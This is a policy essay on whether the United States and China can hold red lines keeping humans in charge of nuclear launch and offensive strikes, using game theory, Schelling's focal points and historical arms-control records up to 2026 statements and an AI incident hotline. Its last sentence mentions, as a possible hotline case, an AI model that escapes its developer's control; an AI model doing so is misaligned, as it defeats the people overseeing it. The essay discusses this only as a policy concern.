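A state that automates nuclear launch while its rival does not gains a few minutes. As critics of an American "dead hand" argued, a country with a secure second strike (forces that could survive an attack and retaliate) does not need those minutes. It can keep human approval while its rival automates and still deter an attack, so the payoff of 2 is reasonable. Automating would add a risk of launching by mistake at a country able to retaliate. Jervis argued more generally that states that could survive a surprise attack can wait to see what the other side does instead of responding to the first ambiguous sign of danger.

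According to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, neither the US nor China made its policy in the Lima statement conditional on the other's. They write that each country thought human control was a good idea for its own reasons, and that the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it.

The payoff of 2 depends on the forces surviving. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts fear American surveillance, improved by AI, could find China's launchers on land and at sea and expose them to precise strikes, while better missile defences intercepted any surviving missiles. If Beijing came to believe this, its payoff for being the only side to keep human approval would fall towards 0, and the nuclear game would become a Stag Hunt. Mobile or hidden launchers would still be a better remedy than automation, because they restore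 the ability to wait.

Speed can decide a conventional battle, since a fleet that fires first may destroy the ships that would have fired back. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic dilemmas, presents autonomous strike drones as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a state that presses ahead alone gains "a decisive edge in the air". The scenario is fictional, but some military thinking resembles it. Yuan writes that Chinese analysts expect AI to speed up the whole cycle from observing the enemy to acting, and hope AI will let China overtake the United States while the technology is changing. Qi considers the tactical level one of the most direct and intense areas of competition between China and the United States, and finds both governments more wary of AI at the nuclear level.

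But using AI gives a larger advantage than skipping human approval. Most of the time saved comes from software that finds and sorts targets, which the red line would allow. If that software cuts an hour's work to five minutes, adding a minute for a person to approve the strike loses little of that gain. Automating alone might then have a payoff of 3.5, and restraint would be the better choice if the rival were more than 67% likely to keep approval. A payoff of 5 is more plausible when jamming cuts the radio link and the only alternative to an autonomous attack is no attack.

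| | Nuclear launch | Conventional offensive strike |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from automating alone | A few minutes, which forces that can survive an attack do not need | Seconds or minutes that may decide a battle, and attacks that continue under jamming |
| Cost of keeping approval alone | Small if retaliation remains possible | Missed targets and perhaps lost battles |
| Cost of one's own accident | Possibly the destruction of the country | Anything from an apology to a war |
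| Current practice | No state is known to let software launch on its own | Drones already complete some attacks without a pilot |
| When restraint pays | Usually, whatever the rival does | Often only if the rival is likely to reciprocate, and perhaps never under heavy jamming |

The nuclear line is easier to share. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) judge the prospects for arms control by weighing a weapon's military value against how horrible people think it is, and then considering whether a limit is politically feasible. A machine that launches nuclear weapons has little military value and horrifies almost everyone, while an autonomous drone that destroys a radar is obviously useful and horrifies fewer people. Perry World House also thinks there may be more room for agreement on AI in nuclear forces than on other nuclear or AI questions. Traditional nuclear diplomacy has fared worse. New START,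 the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

The same reasoning helps explain why the Shenzhen understanding covers only "major" operations. Deciding on an invasion or a large air campaign usually takes days or weeks, so the incentives resemble those for nuclear launch more than those for a drone searching while its signals are jammed.

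### Why a simple line can hold

Even if both sides prefer a limit, they have to settle on the same one. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) proposed an exercise in which several people separately write a rule limiting nuclear weapons. The rule can concern the weapons' size, their targets, who may use them or anything else. The participants win a prize only if they all write the same rule. Schelling predicted that people who chose a simple, all-or-nothing limit would find others who had chosen the same one, and that the rest would find few or none.

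A focal point is a choice people converge on because each expects the others to expect it. Schelling applied the idea to poison gas in a passage from *Arms and Influence*, reproduced in the blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*. "No gas" was the rule each side could most easily guess the other would accept, though some other rules, such as allowing gas only against soldiers or only in defence, might have been sensible. A rule permitting some nuclear weapons would invite endless argument: "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?"

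"A human decides" is just as simple, because a commander who removes the person altogether has clearly broken the rule. If the rule instead required at least three minutes of review for each target, or approval for any strike likely to kill more than 50 people, a commander under fire could argue for two minutes or 60 people, and the other side would have no obvious place to insist on stopping. Schelling thought that breaking one such limit could also weaken others, because it showed that neither side could take limits for granted.

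By this standard, the word "major" is a weak point in the Shenzhen understanding. The Strategy Bridge's *The Threatening Space Between Napoleon and Nukes* quotes Schelling's worry that "there is no stable focal point except at the extremes". No natural boundary separates a major operation from a smaller one, so each government can move the line when convenient. The nuclear line is clearer and has a long tradition of non-use behind it. A line against autonomous strikes would have to take hold while the use of drones in Ukraine was already testing it.

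A breach of a simple rule can still be hard to see. Schelling's examples included national borders, such as the Yalu River between China and North Korea, and an army crossing a river is easy to see. But a missile looks the same whether an officer or a program fired it. A government could also comply with the rule while giving an officer only 20 seconds to approve each target.

In *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (The Diplomat, July 2024), Mathew Jie Sheng Yeo and Hyeyoon Jeong preferred more detailed bargains. They suggested dividing nuclear command into steps and negotiating human involvement in each. The two countries' obligations could differ, so the United States might promise full human control of nuclear targeting in return for a Chinese promise to involve people in the final decision. Experts could write such an agreement if they had months to talk, and it might address more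 of the danger than the simple rule. But it would be harder to remember and interpret in a crisis, so it would work better as an addition to that rule than as a replacement.

### Objections to a shared baseline

Sceptics say a pledge proves nothing if the state making it gives nothing up. Yeo and Jeong thought this was one reason for Beijing's reluctance in 2024. Washington had already committed itself to human control in 2022, so China would have been agreeing in return for something the United States was already doing. Yeo and Jeong considered a formal pact highly implausible. Four months later the two presidents issued the Lima statement, which is less than a formal pact but more than their article led readers to expect.

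The sceptics are right that a pledge that is easy to make reveals little about a state's intentions. For nuclear launch it does not need to, because a state probably benefits from not automating launch even if its rival is lying. A public pledge can still give officials an argument against anyone at home who proposes an automatic system, and Schelling thought that merely talking about a limit as special made both sides more likely to expect it to hold. The objection is much stronger for conventional strikes, because a state that gives up a real advantage needs to believe that its rival is doing the same, and a summit pledge is weak evidence of that.

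MacCarthy and Schonander make a related objection about timing. They want the two governments to exchange technical methods for testing AI and reducing its risks, and to postpone red lines until they have rebuilt some trust. This is sensible advice for limits that depend on reciprocity, but less convincing for nuclear launch, since by their own account the two countries agreed to the Lima statement without much trust.

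Vague wording, which Jiang hoped to prevent with shared definitions, is a more practical problem. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen limit will work. CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) describes an older example, in which China called for a ban only on autonomous weapons that kill indiscriminately and that nobody can recall after activation. A government could support that ban and still build nearly any autonomous weapon it wanted.

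Vague wording can help leaders reach an agreement, and officials can add detail later. Until they do, it may create false confidence. In the game, Washington might think China is 80% likely to keep human approval when Beijing defines approval much more loosely. The two governments could find such differences by discussing specific cases, such as whether a battery may automatically fire back at a launcher, or whether choosing an area for a Harpy counts as approving its targets. If they could not agree on a case, they would at least know that the shared limit did not cover it.

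Some critics fear that a minimum standard will make everything above it seem acceptable. A government that bans AI from launching nuclear weapons could cite the ban when anyone objected to its targeting software. The 2022 CNAS article reports a similar suspicion among retired Chinese military leaders, who saw the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI as a bad-faith way to avoid negotiating restrictions on autonomous weapons. Governments can reduce this danger by stating that leaving a use out of the baseline does not mean approving it. Refusing a baseline would not restrict those uses either. Discussion also widened from nuclear weapons in Lima to major military operations in Shenzhen, so the first limit did not prevent discussion of a second.

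Each side may also suspect the other of using talks to slow it down. American critics expect an agreement to bind the United States more tightly than China, and the 2026 CNAS article concedes that Beijing has a poor record on earlier commitments, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. The article responds that Washington already has a policy on military AI and can promote that policy without giving up capabilities. This argument works for nuclear launch but less well for strikes, where a country that kept its word while its rival cheated could lose battles. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing, for its part, to treat American pressure on its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, as a hidden attempt to hold back its AI industry. A rule about who orders an attack does not limit chips, models or research, so both governments have good reason to keep those subjects out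 of the talks.

The argument is weakest for smaller nuclear states whose forces might not survive a first strike. Qi describes the weaker side's dilemma as "use it or lose it". If being the only side to keep human approval has a value of −2 for such a state instead of 0, restraint is the better choice only when the state thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same. Jervis drew a similar contrast between Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, which could watch trouble on the Continent from a distance, and Austria, which had strong neighbours and could not safely wait. North Korea is an extreme modern case. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, though the law does not say that a machine would give the order.

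A state in this position could authorise several officers to retaliate if its leader died. That would keep a person in the decision but increase the number of people who could launch by mistake or without permission. The United States and China have different incentives, so they do not need to wait for North Korea before accepting a limit. Their agreement would make a mistaken launch by either less likely, but a North Korean launch could still draw both into a war.

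## Earlier agreements between rival powers and why some held

Rival powers have agreed to limit their armed forces many times since 1900, often while preparing to fight each other. Some agreements dealt with accidents and misread signals, as the AI red lines would. Others banned a weapon or restricted how armies and navies could use it. Several have lasted for decades, while others collapsed within weeks of a war starting.

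### Limits on accidents and misunderstanding

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The Soviet Union had already proposed better communication between heads of government, but only as part of a disarmament programme that it would not split up. In December 1962 the United States suggested a direct link between capitals as a separate measure, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The two governments agreed on a teleprinter line the following June and first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

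A hotline sets no limits that either side could break, but it works only if someone answers. The United States and China opened a link between their presidents in 1998. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* gives the text that Washington and Moscow signed on 30 September 1971. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Each would also report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning system, and signs of interference with that system or its communications, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Each would announce in advance any missile launch that went beyond its own territory in the other's direction. Each would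 also maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, though only "as it deems necessary".

Each side could see the other's missile tests, but it could not inspect the other's safeguards or know about unreported false alarms. The agreement was meant to cover events like the American false alarm of November 1979. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Carter within days to complain, so whatever Washington had told Moscow had not reassured him. The agreement has no expiry date. It also requires the two sides to report interference with warning systems, the subject of Kahl's proposed pledge on AI, but it does not forbid such interference.

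The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea has a better documented record. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships sometimes bumped each other, and aircraft made threatening passes over the other side's fleet. The agreement bars the two navies from simulating attacks on each other's ships, launching objects towards them or shining lights on their bridges. Ships that shadow the other fleet must keep a safe distance. Naval attachés pass on complaints, and delegations meet every year to review them, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

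Under the Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement, crews could see whether the other side complied. In April 1980 the Americans counted eight violations around the USS Harlan County, a ship sent to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review of the agreement in Moscow. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, writes that a Pentagon lawyer warned that Moscow might then call the agreement broken, and argued that the review was the right place to seek redress. The delegation went but declined the more lavish parties.

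In 1983 John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said that the agreement had "worked very well". When a kind of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting and it stopped. The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was judging an agreement that his own navy ran, and better relations in the early 1970s may explain some of the drop in incidents. But the talks continued through the worst years of the 1980s, and both sides changed their behaviour because of them.

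The agreement has weaknesses. It leaves much to general standards of conduct, and the U.S. Naval Institute described the conflict between such standards and fixed distances as unresolved after 45 years. The two sides have also let several years pass between some reviews. The United States and China have a looser arrangement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provided for talks on safety but had no comparable list of forbidden acts. They held their first annual meeting under it in July 1998. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan Island, killing the Chinese pilot.

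Rules like those of 1972 would work for uncrewed ships. A robot vessel that simulates an attack breaks the rule whether a sailor or a program steers it, and the other ship's crew can film the violation. But such rules govern how a vessel behaves and don't specify who decides to fire.

### Pledges nobody could verify

In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that by 30 May their strategic missiles would no longer be aimed at each other's countries. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting*, the Americans removed the target data from three types of missile. The guidance computer of the fourth, the older Minuteman III, always needs a target, so they aimed it at points in the open ocean.

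An American official told reporters in Moscow that the missiles the United States had agreed to aim away from Russia could be aimed back within minutes, and that nobody would verify the change, according to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1994). Asked whether the Russians had objected to verification, the official answered, "No, the issue didn't really come up."

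Clinton and President Jiang Zemin agreed in Beijing on 27 June 1998 not to target their nuclear missiles at each other's countries. An attempt the year before had failed because China wanted the two countries also to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, a condition it eventually dropped. *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles* (Erlanger, 1998) reported that American doctrine rejected no-first-use promises as essentially meaningless and unverifiable. Nuclear experts thought much the same of detargeting, yet Washington wanted it. The United States had less to lose from detargeting, which could be reversed in minutes, than from a no-first-use promise, which would have ruled out an option it kept partly for the sake of its Asian allies.

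Diamond reported in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* that Clinton said the 1998 agreement "would completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch. That was an exaggeration, since removing a missile's target does not stop it from launching and can only change where it lands.

The pledge also did not cover war plans. In November 1997, seven months before the Beijing summit, Clinton had ordered the military to target more Chinese facilities with nuclear weapons. US Strategic Command then put China back into the main US nuclear war plan, according to the Nautilus Institute's *China in US Nuclear War Planning* (2000). This was compatible with the pledge because a plan can include targets that have not been loaded into missiles.

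In 2009, the United States and China reaffirmed their promise not to aim strategic nuclear weapons at each other. In the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), they joined Russia, Britain and France in declaring that none of their nuclear weapons were aimed at each other or at any other state. Seven weeks later, Russia invaded Ukraine, and President Putin put its nuclear forces on higher alert. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the five has done what it declared.

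These pledges are the closest parallels to a promise that a human will decide. Both kinds of promise concern a setting inside a machine that the other side cannot see and the owner can change quickly. Nearly three decades without a proven violation of the Chinese-American pledge are therefore weak evidence that both countries have complied. A similar record would also be weak evidence of compliance with a pledge on AI.

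Detargeting still had some value, because an American missile launched by accident would probably have fallen into the sea, whatever Russia or China did. Keeping a person in charge of nuclear launch likewise benefits a state regardless of what its rivals do. American and Russian officers also described to each other in detail how they would remove the targets, which the official in Moscow called astonishing. American and Chinese officers could similarly explain how a launch order reaches their forces and which steps require a person to act, without giving away codes or locations.

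### Bans on a whole class of weapon

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, said the convention "does not have enforcement machinery" (White House, *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, National Security Advisor Sandy Berger*, 1998). A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

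The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three sponsors. After signing it, the Soviet Union greatly expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

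The Biological Weapons Convention was clearly worded, but the Soviet Union violated it anyway. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because its officials thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. Soviet leaders evidently valued them more, and a vaccine laboratory makes good cover for a weapons laboratory. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, count the ban among the most successful arms control agreements despite its violators. That is fair for most of its members, but for two decades the convention did not restrain the Soviet Union, Washington's main rival.

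The ban on blinding lasers has held better. States adopted it in October 1995 as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or cannot be aimed at soldiers alone. The ban covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. By then a Chinese company was marketing one and the United States had prototypes, but no army had fielded them widely. The protocol has no inspections either, but no army is known to have regularly used such a weapon since.

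Scharre and Lamberth argue that the ban on blinding lasers has succeeded because armies give up little by following it. They can still disable an enemy with "dazzlers", lasers that blind people temporarily. The ban also defines the prohibited weapons by what they are meant to do, so engineers have not made it obsolete by changing a wavelength or a power level. A rule about who decides to launch would likewise apply to software that nobody has yet invented.

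Timing helped too. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a new weapon is easier to ban before armed forces depend on it and before it has advocates inside the defence ministry. As far as anyone knows, nuclear launch by AI is still at that early stage, but autonomous strikes are past it, since both sides in Ukraine are using or testing them.

### Rules that failed in war

The traditional law of naval warfare protected the crews of merchant ships. A warship could stop a merchant vessel, search it for military supplies and sometimes sink it, but it first had to warn the crew and get them to safety. A submarine could hardly do this. It had no room for prisoners, and once it surfaced, it lost the concealment that was its main advantage and could be rammed even by a cargo ship.

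German submarines mostly followed the rules in the first months of the First World War. But Britain had armed many of its merchant ships. It told the United States that these ships would never fire first, while secretly instructing their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone where it would sink merchant ships without warning. In May a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing more than 1,000 people. American protests then led Germany to hold back for long periods, until it lifted all restrictions in early 1917.

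After the First World War, Britain proposed banning submarines altogether. France and others replied that the fault lay in how Germany had used them. Governments instead reaffirmed the old rules, which the war had shown to be unworkable for submarines, in a 1922 treaty that never took effect and again in 1930 and 1936. On the day Britain entered the Second World War, Hitler ordered German submarines to obey them. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and any ship with a radio could now report a submarine's position. Germany began to loosen its orders within weeks. The United States, which had led the protests, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

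The rules against sinking merchant ships without warning failed, even though violations were easy to detect, because a captain who obeyed them risked losing both the target and the submarine. A military whose drones must turn back when jamming cuts their link faces a similar problem. The comparison is too pessimistic when the link works, because waiting for approval is then only a small disadvantage, while surfacing could get a submarine crew killed.

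Restraint in bombing cities broke down in another way, through a navigation error. In the summer of 1940, Britain and Germany were both still trying to avoid a bombing war against each other's civilians. On 24 August, several German crews got lost at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler promised to destroy British cities, and each government believed it was retaliating.

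Even in World War II, neither side used poison gas on the battlefield against the other. Scharre and Lamberth give one reason that Schelling's argument about simple rules leaves out: leaders could keep gas in stockpiles under central control, whereas bombers were already flying every night under junior officers. Nuclear weapons can also be kept under central control, but armed drones are more like the bombers, so mistakes by any of many crews or many copies of the same software could break a limit on them.

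### Scoring the two red lines

Scharre and Lamberth conclude from cases like these that whether states want to limit a weapon depends above all on its military value. Whether they can carry out the limit depends on how clear it is, how many states must agree and whether each can see that the others comply. Legal form seems to matter little, if at all. States have broken binding treaties in wartime and kept informal understandings for decades, because fear of retaliation matters more than the law.

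These conditions are best used as a checklist, because Scharre and Lamberth drew them from the same history they are supposed to explain and did not test them statistically. The table applies the conditions to the agreements with the most instructive records and then to the two AI red lines.

| Limit | Military value given up | Clarity of the line | States needed | Can rivals check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
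| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Low | Good for named acts, weaker for distances | Two | Yes, at sea | Mostly held |
| Not aiming missiles, 1994 and 1998 | Almost none | Good | Two for each pledge | No | Unknown |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low to Washington, high to Moscow | Good for weapons, weaker for research | Many | Hardly | Soviet Union cheated for two decades |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Good | Few makers at first | Partly, through injuries | Held so far |
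| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | Very high | Poor in practice | All major navies | Yes | Collapsed |
| **No nuclear launch by AI** | Low if forces can survive an attack | Good for the launch decision, poor for the software behind it | Two to begin, nine in all | No | |
| **No offensive strike without a human decision** | Moderate, high under jamming | Good if a person must approve each attack, poor if only "major" operations count | Two to begin, eventually dozens | Hardly | |

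The military value of what each agreement restricted explains the results better than how easily compliance could be checked. The rules limiting submarine attacks collapsed even though rivals could easily observe violations. Nobody could observe where missiles were aimed, but neither government had much reason to cheat. Secrecy is most dangerous when a government also wants what it has promised to give up, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

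On this evidence, the red line on nuclear command has a good chance of holding. It requires about as little of states as detargeting did, and a state would gain even less from cheating secretly than Moscow did, because a launch system kept secret, as Perimeter was, deters nobody. The chance falls if states extend the line to warning and decision-support software, which is useful and hard to define.

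The line against autonomous strikes has two of the weaknesses listed in the table. In heavy jamming it would demand a sacrifice like that of the submarine crews, and a violation would be almost as easy to hide as a Soviet laboratory. It is more likely to hold in peacetime encounters, when requiring approval is a small sacrifice and neither side is yet fighting for survival. Scharre and Lamberth also found that complicated rules last better in peacetime than in war. That favours a version like Kahl's, which would lapse if the two countries went to war.

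The two red lines also differ in how many states would need to agree to them. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and American and Russian negotiators reached many of their agreements without anyone else. Perry World House doubts that this Cold War model can be adapted to three nuclear peers, since a limit on warhead numbers between two of them would have to allow for the third. A pledge about who orders a launch avoids this problem, because the United States loses nothing to Russia by keeping a promise to China. A limit on autonomous drones would need many more parties. The modules that Ukrainian officials found in Russian drones were cheap commercial products, so dozens of states could build similar weapons, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would reduce the danger only between those two.

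### Software that can change unseen

From a satellite, a missile with a nuclear warhead looks much like one with a conventional warhead, so Cold War negotiators limited or banned certain classes of missile altogether, whatever they carried. The 1922 treaty limiting the fleets of the naval powers had no provision for checking compliance, perhaps because nobody could build a battleship in secret.

That solution is much harder to apply to AI, because the same drone can wait for approval one day and attack without it the next. Governments could ban all small armed drones, as Scharre and Lamberth suggest for one kind of swarm, but the United States and China are unlikely to give up every weapon capable of autonomy, and they cannot abolish the computers in nuclear command. Inspectors who examined the software would know only what it did that day. A state that wanted to cheat on a missile treaty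 had to build missiles, whereas a state cheating on an AI agreement could install different software on thousands of weapons at once after the inspectors left.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the strongest verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty had no known major failures, while weaker predecessors had significant ones. This record gives reason for qualified optimism about AI agreements, but mainly those that limit the development of systems needing enormous computing power. A targeting program that runs on a module the size of a credit card is much harder to find.

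Hidden software also weakens the fear of retaliation that sustains many limits. Survivors could testify that a submarine had sunk their merchant ship without warning, but the crew of a patrol boat sunk by a drone would not know whether an officer had approved the attack. A government could therefore break the rule without being punished, or keep it and suffer retaliation anyway because its rival wrongly concluded that a machine chose the target.

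Changeable software makes a promise easier to give in one way, because being the only state to comply is less frightening if it cannot last long. A state that keeps human approval, and discovers that its rival has not, might switch its own weapons to autonomous mode in hours, whereas a navy that had scrapped its battleships would need years to replace them. But switching only helps if the autonomous mode already exists and crews have practised with it. Perry World House notes that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, even when the technology changes fast. A government that wanted this option would have to develop, test and rehearse the mode it had promised not to use. The US Army did roughly that with the Patriot's automatic mode, and its crews used it in the next war.

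## What the United States and China have said and agreed

Both governments had policies on military AI before their presidents took up the subject. The American policies are more detailed, at least in public, and treat nuclear weapons much more strictly than other weapons.

### American policy

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by Congress and chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended in its March 2021 final report that the United States publicly affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because it expected Russia and China to break one and saw no way to detect violations.

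The Biden administration followed the advice on nuclear weapons in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the public statement of American nuclear policy. It promised to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end nuclear use. The promise covers the officers who assess a warning ("informing") and the crews who launch ("executing"). But the review did not define "critical", and an officer can be in the loop while knowing only what the software displays. Britain and France made nearly the same promise that year.

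A new administration can replace a posture review, but Congress made part of the policy more durable in the defence act that Biden signed in December 2024. Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The word "should" makes this closer to a statement of policy than to a ban.

For other weapons the main document is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires "appropriate" human judgement. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, has explained that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The directive does not require a human to approve each attack, though people often say it does. A commander who sends a Harpy-type drone to search an area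 for radars could meet the standard without approving any of the targets.

The directive's requirement for senior review also has exceptions. Defensive systems that an operator supervises, such as a ship's gun in automatic mode, don't need it. For other systems, the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need, so the requirement is weakest in the kind of crisis where a mistaken strike would do the most harm. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress, though it must report changes within 30 days. The AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in 2026 partly over fully autonomous weapons, which the directive regulates but allows.

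### Chinese policy

Since 2018, China has called for a ban on using autonomous weapons, but not on developing them, and only for weapons that meet a narrow definition. In a paper for UN talks in 2022, Chinese diplomats listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon. It is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns from its surroundings, so that its abilities grow beyond what people expected.

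Most readers take this to mean that a weapon must have all five features, which hardly any real weapon would. The definition would exclude any weapon with a working off switch. It would exclude even the quadcopters that reportedly killed soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024, because nothing suggests that they taught themselves new abilities.

The same paper describes "acceptable" autonomous weapons as those that stay under human control and that people can suspend at any time. This standard is in one respect stricter than the American one, since a drone that has lost its radio link cannot meet it. But such a drone is not necessarily "unacceptable" either. Most of the weapons that armies now want for fighting under jamming fall between China's two categories.

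In March 2026 China's defence ministry called for human primacy in military uses of AI. The principle covers every military use, including nuclear command, but does not specify what software must not do. The Communist Party's Central Military Commission, rather than the ministry, commands the armed forces. No public Chinese document sets out a review procedure like the Pentagon's, so outsiders cannot tell what a Chinese weapons designer must do to comply with the principle.

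China's best-known nuclear pledge, made in 1964, is never to use nuclear weapons first. It does not specify who or what would order retaliation. Before the Lima meeting, China had not publicly made a promise like the American one about human control.

### The Lima statement

Before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and out of the control of nuclear warheads. They agreed only to hold talks on AI. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials met once for the AI talks, in Geneva later that month, and issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about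 American restrictions on their technology.

China did so on 16 November 2024, when the presidents met in Lima, more than three and a half years after Schmidt's commission recommended seeking the pledge. According to the American account, the two presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese account included the same commitment. They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

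The Lima statement is a political commitment, which either side can abandon without breaking international law. Neither side signed a text, and the statement did not provide for inspections or further meetings. Biden left office two months later.

The statement is also narrower than the policy the United States already had. The posture review requires human involvement in informing and executing the president's decision, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. If China let software receive a valid order from Xi and fire the missiles with no crew involved, that would be consistent with the Lima statement, because a person would still have decided to use nuclear weapons. If the United States did the same, it would breach the posture review. The Lima statement also doesn't cover software that assesses warnings, because that software informs the decision but doesn't make it.

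In the Lima statement, both governments published the same commitment, so a Chinese diplomat cannot tell an American counterpart who cites it that Beijing never agreed to it. The 2026 agreements vary a good deal in this respect.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two presidents agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), they also agreed to describe their countries' relationship as "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". American arms controllers usually use "strategic stability" to mean that neither nuclear power is tempted to strike first. But the full phrase was originally Chinese, and Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* noted that it concerns politics and economics as much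 as the military balance, so it would be a mistake to read a nuclear commitment into it.

The two accounts of that summit also differed on substance. According to Arms Control Today, the White House claimed the two sides had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and that North Korea should give up its own, but the Chinese statements affirmed neither point.

Observers disagreed about how much the meeting had achieved on AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited it with putting AI issues on a more pragmatic footing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* gave a less favorable assessment, listing AI and military technology among the hard questions that the new trade arrangements left "outside the room". Both assessments can be right, because an agreement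 to talk about AI does not settle how armies may use it.

The first round of talks took place four months later, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Youth Online, a state news site, reported that the round was part of the two countries' trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng and then announced that they had agreed on an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents. Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026) recorded that a New York Times reporter asked China's foreign ministry to confirm this on 24 September.

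The presidents met that day with different messages about AI. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026), an Associated Press report, quoted Trump as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is". He said China held the same position and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). At the meeting, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

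Even so, the visit produced an agreement. The White House listed the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted the passage on AI. The two countries had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers for AI because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

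Beijing confirmed Bessent's announcement in writing within days. The Chinese list of results, as China Youth Online reported it, contained the same dialogue, November date and channel. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, made the channel the headline of its story on the visit.

The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list kept the ordinary Chinese word for AI. Asked about this, the foreign ministry said that China respected the American wording and that all parties could discuss the matter and "seek consensus", in a statement carried by Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. The call to seek consensus suggests that China had not agreed to the term.

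Statements on Iran followed a similar pattern. In May, the White House reported an agreement that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon. Both governments later said that Iran should honour its own commitment not to develop one, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China had thus moved towards the American claim, but in milder words.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. It is also unclear whether the channel is for military incidents. Economic officials negotiated it, and Bessent described it as a line for AI safety incidents, which could mean an AI model that helps hackers or escapes its developer's control.

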